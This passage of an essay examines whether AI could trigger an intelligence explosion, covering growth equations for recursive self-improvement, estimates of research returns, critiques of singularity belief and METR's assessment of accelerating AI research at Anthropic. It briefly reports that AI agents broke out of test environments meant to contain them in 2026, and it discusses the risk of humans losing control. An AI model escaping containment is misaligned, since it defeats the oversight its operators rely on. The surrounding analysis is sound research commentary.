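They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change the world. A highly capable system has little power if its operators give it few permissions, monitor it and can stop it. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and people to spend a growing share of their work directing AI. They think firms will have commercial reasons to control AI well, because accidents are expensive and drive customers away.

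In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about the economy, where growth was average and unemployment below 5%, but was much more worried about the dangers of AI. In their reply in May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) stressed that slow adoption protects jobs but not computer networks. A hospital has to buy a product, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a new model, but a criminal can use it the same day. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on stronger defences throughout society to protect against misuse.

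That month, they and three colleagues also examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the prompt nor the code. Still, they counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

In July, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and that he wasn't losing sleep over that possibility (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). A month later, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argued that most tests of whether AI can do research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. In the more open-ended tests described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended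 AI research?*, the researchers who had written two unpublished papers rejected the agents' attempts to answer the same questions.

Narayanan's exception is a large one. Slow adoption gives people time because hospitals and banks have to change before AI can transform them, but an AI company can use a new model to help build the next one on the day the new model finishes training. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers already use AI to write more than 80% of their code, but have to check it line by line. Yang, a researcher, told the magazine that this isn't yet genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which parts of the code the AI should improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

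Other critics object to the word "normal". oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* similarly argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do. Gradual disempowerment is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the label, because people could hand over decisions at the pace they expect and still end up unable to take them back.

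So far the economy has behaved much as they predicted. Their confidence about control has held up less well. They recommend limited permissions and close monitoring, but in 2026 AI agents broke out of test environments meant to contain them. They could reply that engineers learn from such failures, as aircraft engineers did, and that is a good reply as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from.

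### Religion and present harms

Some critics care less about whether a singularity is possible than about why people believe in it. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil to ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, a flawed world gives way to a perfect one, and believers exchange their mortal bodies for better ones. The anthropologist Beth Singler found similar patterns online. In a 2018 article, she compared Pascal's wager with Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it.

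The prediction of a singularity does resemble a religious story, but that doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later found strong evidence for it. The resemblance is still a reason to be careful with testimony, because when a story appeals to people whatever the evidence, we learn less from the number of experts who believe it and have to look at their arguments. The same is true of disbelief, since it is comforting to think that nothing much will change.

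Reading the singularity as a prophecy of the end of the world yields few predictions that events could contradict. One might be that believers will keep postponing the date, as people who predict the end of the world do. But Kurzweil has kept his original date for human-level AI, and Geoffrey Hinton now expects it sooner than he once did.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object more to the effects of believing in a singularity. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the movements behind the pursuit of AGI, from transhumanism to longtermism, inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that talk of saving or ending humanity helps AI companies avoid responsibility for harms they already cause, such as the exploitation of workers. Like Yudkowsky, they want companies to stop trying to build AGI. They want developers to build systems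 with a defined purpose instead, which engineers can test properly.

Fear of extinction doesn't seem to distract the public much from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Donations are different, because money given to one cause can't go to another. Thorstad writes that belief in a singularity helped to shift charitable giving away from global health and development. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, from Into AI Safety, he argues for working on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism instead.

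Lawmakers can act on present harms without deciding who is right about the singularity. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't count against laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 also make it harder to separate worries about present harms from worries about losing control, because a company whose AI breaks into someone else's computers has both caused a present harm and lost control of a machine.

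## Whether machine self-improvement would speed up or fade

Thorstad and most of the people he criticises agree that good ideas get harder to find, but disagree about whether a growing workforce of AI researchers would more than offset the growing difficulty. Economists can write this question as a short equation. It is easiest to understand by starting with the failed 1960 forecast of an infinite world population, which used almost the same mathematics.

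### The curve that ended on a Friday

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the forecast in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In round numbers, the curve gives the population as 200 billion divided by the number of years left until Friday 13 November 2026. That works out to 1.6 billion people in 1900, with 127 years left, and 3 billion in 1960, with 67 years left, which are both about right.

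On such a curve the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time left. With exponential growth, a population that doubles every fifty years becomes enormous but remains finite at every date.

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why a hyperbola fits so much of history. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) summarises his work, population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size over the past million years. His explanation was that more people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming make it possible to feed more people, who then have still more ideas.

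The curve failed because people broke this loop. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, within a decade of the forecast, and is now below 1%. People kept having ideas and growing more food. But as they became richer and more of their children survived, they chose to have fewer, so extra food no longer led to extra people. The curve gives about 12 billion people for 2010, when there were 7 billion.

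The forecasters therefore could not tell from two thousand years of good fit whether the feedback loop would continue. An AI company can turn better software into more research labour by running more copies of it, so this step does not depend on people deciding to have children, though other parts of the AI loop could still break.

### The growth equation

In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, set out the AI version of the loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They used an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

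dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to that labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the software's quality halves the percentage by which the same workforce can improve it per month.

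With a fixed number of human researchers, growth fades. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in step with A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+e), where e = λ − β

and c is a constant. The percentage growth rate is then cA^e, and its future depends on the sign of e. If e is positive, better software grows faster. If e is negative, it grows more slowly, and if e is zero, growth stays exponential. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when e is positive.

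Two examples show how much depends on e. Both begin at a growth rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. Software improvements alone now raise the efficiency of AI training at about this rate, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues use.

In one example, the central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β give an e of 1.40 − 1.01, or 0.39. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The doublings take 3.9 months, 3.0 months, 2.3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 16.7 months. This time to infinity can also be calculated directly as 1 ÷ (0.39 × 0.154), where 0.154 is the starting growth rate per month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.5).

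In the other example, e is −0.4, as when λ is 0.6 and β is 1. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 0.76, so after five doublings the rate is a quarter of its starting value.

| Time needed for | e = −0.4 | e = 0 | e = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first doubling | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.9 months |
| five doublings | 49 months | 22.5 months | 12.3 months |
| ten doublings | 20 years | 45 months | 15.5 months |
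| infinitely many doublings | never | never | 16.7 months |

The two example companies complete their first doubling only about five weeks apart. But one completes ten doublings, which make its software a thousand times better, in well under two years, while the other takes two decades. Measurements of both companies in their first half-year, made with today's rough tools, might not show any difference between them.

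The equation must stop applying by the time it predicts software of infinite quality. A more useful measure is when progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. With e at 0.39, that happens after 15 months, when the software is about 370 times as good. Chan and colleagues get about 17 months because they let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months, which also puts infinity at 19 months.

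The value of 1.40 for λ is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Most economists assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, e falls to 0.28 and the point at which the model reaches infinity moves to about 23 months. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but r alone isn't enough to work out how soon.

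### Millions of researchers and four frictions

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, though they say this could be off by a factor of ten either way. They estimate that the chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. They assume that systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems.

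Four things could slow machine self-improvement: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that unavoidably take time.

A shortage of data may be the least serious of these for AI research, though it could matter a great deal in other fields. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. AI systems can write their own training material, but this works badly without an outside check. Zhang and colleagues describe a system, Self-Refine, that criticised and rewrote its own answers but stopped improving after a few rounds. Other models made their answers worse when they revised them without feedback. Models trained on the output of earlier models can also lose variety with each generation. In programming and mathematics, however, a computer can test whether an attempt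 worked, and the model can learn from the result. Much of AI research can be checked this way too, because researchers can often measure whether a change made training faster, but such checks are much slower in biology.

Tasks that resist automation are a bigger problem. In the usual equation, a thousand weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli (2026) notes that this is odd in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

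Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency, the amount of work they do on those tasks with a given number of chips. An intelligence explosion requires both to grow quickly enough. If only efficiency grows, a company has millions of automated researchers that can't proceed until people finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability grows, the company has to spread the same number of automated researchers over more tasks.

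Tadepalli estimated the growth of capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete successfully half the time. On his central figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. If people alone could do half of all the work today, three more doublings would leave them with about 3%, which looks fast enough. But he assumes that length is what makes a task hard, and METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software and research work. An AI system could still be bad at choosing a promising research question, even though that may take a good scientist only an afternoon.

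### The evidence on returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, makes the best-known case that research gets harder. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites comes from their work, and they found the same pattern in crops and drugs. Across the American economy, research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, a figure Forethought also uses. At that rate effort doubles about every sixteen years, yet the economy did not grow any faster.

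This leaves open whether r is above 1. When progress is steady, r is roughly the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. The eighteenfold rise in effort is about four doublings, and the millionfold rise in transistors per chip over the same period is about twenty, so r for chips was near 5. Productivity in the American economy grew by less than 2% a year while research effort grew by 4.3%, which puts r for the whole economy below one half. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, even though r for chips was well above 1.

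These figures count spending on both equipment and people. In a software explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed and only labour grows, so the relevant r is lower.

For AI software, Chan and colleagues rely mainly on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, with wide ranges around them. For language models, the central estimate is 1.9, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 3.2. In the other two areas, the range extends well below 1, in one case to 0.4.

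In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found a value of 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data. Their 90% range was 1.3 to 6.9 for programs that solve logic puzzles, entirely above 1, and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a method of planning and scheduling. Although chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, the chess result is the one careful measurement in software, and it is below 1, which implies fading.

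The estimates for AI may be too high because they come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some of the progress credited to better software may have needed those chips. The Transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. The estimates may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way.

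Tadepalli estimated r more directly. By his estimates, AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed task each year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. That gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. His value for capability is 3.45. He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs and found that both values exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Efficiency had the lower value in 80% of the draws. He warns against reading the 49% as the chance of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

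He divides one growth rate by another, a method that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho noticed had probably overstated the returns substantially in their chess data. If it overstates them here by even a tenth, the central estimate falls below 1.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a group led by the economist Tom Cunningham of METR examined whether the self-improvement loop can already sustain itself. They measured progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, and that a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To sustain the loop, those seven points must make research about three times as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point. Based on reports from companies and engineers, they put the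 actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points make research less than twice as productive, and progress would slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips.

The 9% is a rough figure based partly on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. It doesn't conflict with Tadepalli's result, because they describe a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Tadepalli asks where the loop would lead if present trends continued and people's share kept shrinking.

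According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), surveys of AI researchers also support the possibility that progress will speed up rapidly. In one survey published in 2024, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machine intelligence.

### Looking for a singularity in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He reasoned that if one were near, productivity growth should be speeding up, owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income, and people should be spending a growing share of their money on information goods as these become cheaper. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

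Nordhaus's tests work well for the claim that growth is about to rise sharply across the whole economy, but they would give little warning of an intelligence explosion inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help people improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. A company might have systems that are very good at speeding up training runs while most firms have hardly changed how they work. AI software could then improve ever faster without any effect that Nordhaus's tests would detect in the national accounts.

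If better AI systems bring in more revenue, a company can use the money to buy more chips and data and build still better systems. This loop is slower than the one through software because it requires new chip factories and power stations, but it could keep growth going when the software loop alone would fade.

### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models it released. An extra million AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips.

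How long the queue gets depends on how large an experiment has to be. If a small trial of fixed size is enough to show whether an idea works, then making software ten times as efficient lets the company run ten times as many trials on the chips it already has, and computing power never becomes much of an obstacle. But a trial may be reliable only if it is at least 1% as large as the biggest training run. In that case, the same gain makes the biggest run ten times as large in effect, so each trial has to be ten times as large too, and the company can run no more trials than before, however many AI researchers it has.

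Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to find out which of these is closer to the truth, using differences in the prices of labour and computing power at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers sometimes predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, which makes an explosion more likely. But ideas that look good at a small scale often disappoint at a large one, and AI researchers may not be able to overcome this problem by thinking harder.

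Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that the AI researchers themselves run on and leaves out the chips needed for experiments. A shortage of those chips could prevent an explosion even in many of the draws that he counts as explosions.

### Faster than exponential, but without a date

The equation with e in it makes faster-than-exponential growth look inseparable from a finite-time singularity. If e is even slightly above zero, growth accelerates and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that this is a quirk of the equation. Take instead

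dA/dt = A × log A

This equation might describe A researchers who each become slightly more productive as their community grows. A's growth rate keeps rising, but A never reaches infinity. A might grow from 10 to 100 in one period, to 10,000 in the next period of the same length, and to 100 million in the one after that. Ray Kurzweil thought this equation more plausible than one with a singularity because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

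Few equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord's more important point is that all of the growth equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, improvement comes in rounds. An AI system helps design a successor, engineers train the successor, and only then does it start work. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

Suppose each round of self-improvement takes three months and squares the machines' quality, from 10 to 100 to 10,000. After ten years, or forty rounds, their quality would be enormous but still finite, as it would be under any rule that adds a finite amount each round. To reach infinity by a definite date, infinitely many rounds would have to happen before then, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero.

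The time each round takes also has to shrink quickly enough. If the rounds take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), ten rounds take about three years, a thousand take seven and a half, and the total has no limit. Ord proves that a process of this kind leads to a singularity if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. The size of each improvement hardly matters. In the first example, quality would become infinite within two years even if every round added only one point.

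In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that would satisfy both conditions. AI systems design computer chips, and their first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and by the end of the fourth year speed is infinite. But someone has to build a factory for each new chip, and faster thinking does little to shorten construction.

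Li and colleagues reached a similar result by adding a delay to Chan and colleagues' equation. They assumed that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed time, while ideas get harder to find straight away. They proved that a fixed delay of any length keeps the model from ever reaching infinity, whatever the value of r. A delay of a few months is realistic, since the largest training runs now take three months or more. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, quality in their model is eventually squared about every 6.4 months.

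If quality were squared twice a year, people would hardly have time to adapt, even without a singularity. Ord makes the same point with a much milder case, in which AI systems make research ten times as fast but it accelerates no further. Each year would still bring a decade of progress.

The proof by Li and colleagues also covers only a loop in which all the feedback comes late. Companies have faster loops. An AI system can rewrite its own instructions and tools in minutes, and engineers can keep training an existing model instead of starting again. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon unless someone changes the underlying model. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

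He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research, then speeds up as AI systems take over and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and then levels off as the software approaches some limit. On this view, an equation with a singularity could describe the second phase quite well but still predict the wrong ending.

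Companies could also change the outcome by moving AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues found that permanently assigning a constant share of them to safety only delays the singularity in the model. If the share instead rises with the quality of the software, growth becomes merely exponential. In that case, the share reaches 47% when the software is ten times as good as today's and 85% when it is a thousand times as good. Slower growth in capabilities would not by itself guarantee that safety research kept up.

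### What to measure

The most useful number to know would be how fast AI systems become more efficient at a fixed task. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than knowing all his other inputs combined. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could narrow that range considerably by publishing how much computing power each new model needs to match the previous one on the same tasks.

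Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. There is almost no data on how much goes to running these systems, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

To help settle the dispute about experiments, a company could give some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, choosing the teams at random, and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest running the experiment with AI researchers instead of human ones, or asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, but better than what outsiders have now.

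Ord wants companies to report their generation times for both the main training run and the later training on tasks with checkable answers. If these times stopped falling while each new model improved on the previous one by about as much as before, that would suggest progress was settling into a fast but steady pace.

He also warns against treating some signs as proof of a singularity. If an AI system's score grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but the score would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued. METR's time horizon could become infinite without anything dramatic happening, because this would only mean that a system no longer failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection.

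Even with perfect records, an observer might get little warning of an explosion. Li and colleagues imagined one who sees every new idea as it arrives, knows the starting pace, and has to tell an explosion from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error. With e at 0.39 and ideas that each improve the software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take between six and seven months to arrive and leave about ten months before the singularity. If progress comes instead in a few breakthroughs that each double the software's quality, the observer needs nine of them, and on average less than two months remain.

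Real observers see far less than this. For now, they depend on what companies choose to publish and on occasional outside investigations, such as METR's at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report the main figures.

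## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at the companies that build it, but it is much less clear by how much, or whether each gain will speed up the next. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

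### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training and headcount. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the investigators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

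The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's chart shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

Brinsa explains that that interval covers only the error in each model's score, so the true uncertainty is wider. METR also had to choose which models to include and make assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

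It also matters whether the scores jumped once or have been rising faster ever since. A single jump might come from one unusually large model and never happen again. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. The redrawn trend fitted the data quite well. But dprkay suspected that some of the points came from versions of the same underlying model, in which case the chart contains fewer independent measurements than it seems to.

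METR thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is also higher because of these models than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5. Released models alone would have made a weaker case for any acceleration.

METR's overall estimate of a doubling also takes into account interviews and the redacted evidence. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project accepted the estimate.

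### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, because Anthropic's training compute had not grown faster than before. It thought other things had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Hiring may be one cause of the acceleration, and one Anthropic researcher named it as probably the biggest. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but with AI assistance they now try far more ideas. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed on AI's share, so the 80% figure is best treated as an informed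 guess.

AI progress has also sped up before for a reason that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. A new training method can therefore cause a speedup that looks like the start of self-improvement.

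METR found that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers much more than replacing them. Working entirely by itself, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". So Anthropic does not yet meet the equations' condition for explosive growth, which is that AI systems do all the research.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of chips, data or ideas would stop progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

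The speed-up could be real but unable to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a company could double its pace with AI's help and still slow down once it stopped adding people and chips. METR's report doesn't refute this estimate, but it makes it more important to know whether the gain in research productivity per index point is rising.

### The redacted evidence

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether progress will accelerate further.

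Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one if the speed-up is dangerous, but it also means the public will see less as the danger grows. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

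METR disclosed some conflicts of interest. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

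Anthropic's public statements were less alarming than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a reader who learned only that the figure was below two would have been misled. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

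The number matters because Anthropic has committed to thresholds for automated research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier report in which Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show this, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because it had better evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

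### What developers and their staff report

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and in every economic model he tried, output more than doubled. For example, if output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But if AI systems write twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output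 only doubles. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

According to other Anthropic figures listed by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic can't necessarily train models 52 times as fast, because its engineers have presumably already tuned the code they use for real training runs. Anthropic published these figures days after filing to sell shares to the public, and nobody outside the company audited them.

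Anthropic employees gave even higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions and gave the question little thought.

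Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI has made them 12 times as productive, the company would not make progress 12 times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run. If AI had made staff 12 times as productive but overall progress only 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of staff productivity would have sped up progress by just 16%.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of productivity. If AI makes staff four times as productive, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have its employees do everything, including thinking and sitting in meetings, four times as fast. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

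People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

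### Work that a computer can't mark

The index METR used measures performance on tasks that have exact specifications and that a computer can usually grade. Developers train models on such tasks, so the models may improve faster at them than at research as a whole, in which case the index would overstate progress. The estimate of 1.9 may also be too high because Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look fast by comparison.

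But the index may also understate progress. METR found that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Models already get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's tests, so a much better model can score only slightly higher.

METR tried to measure the harder kind of work in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a large part of AI research, so this is fairly strong evidence that the models can't yet take over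 the whole job.

The two July case studies support the same conclusion. In both, researchers rejected AI agents' attempts at questions from the researchers' own unpublished papers. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. But the researchers had already worked on the same questions, so they could see what was wrong much better than an automatic marker could.

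Naam makes the strongest case that test scores mislead, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. On real work at Google, AI systems succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes, after he adjusted it for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from test scores gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

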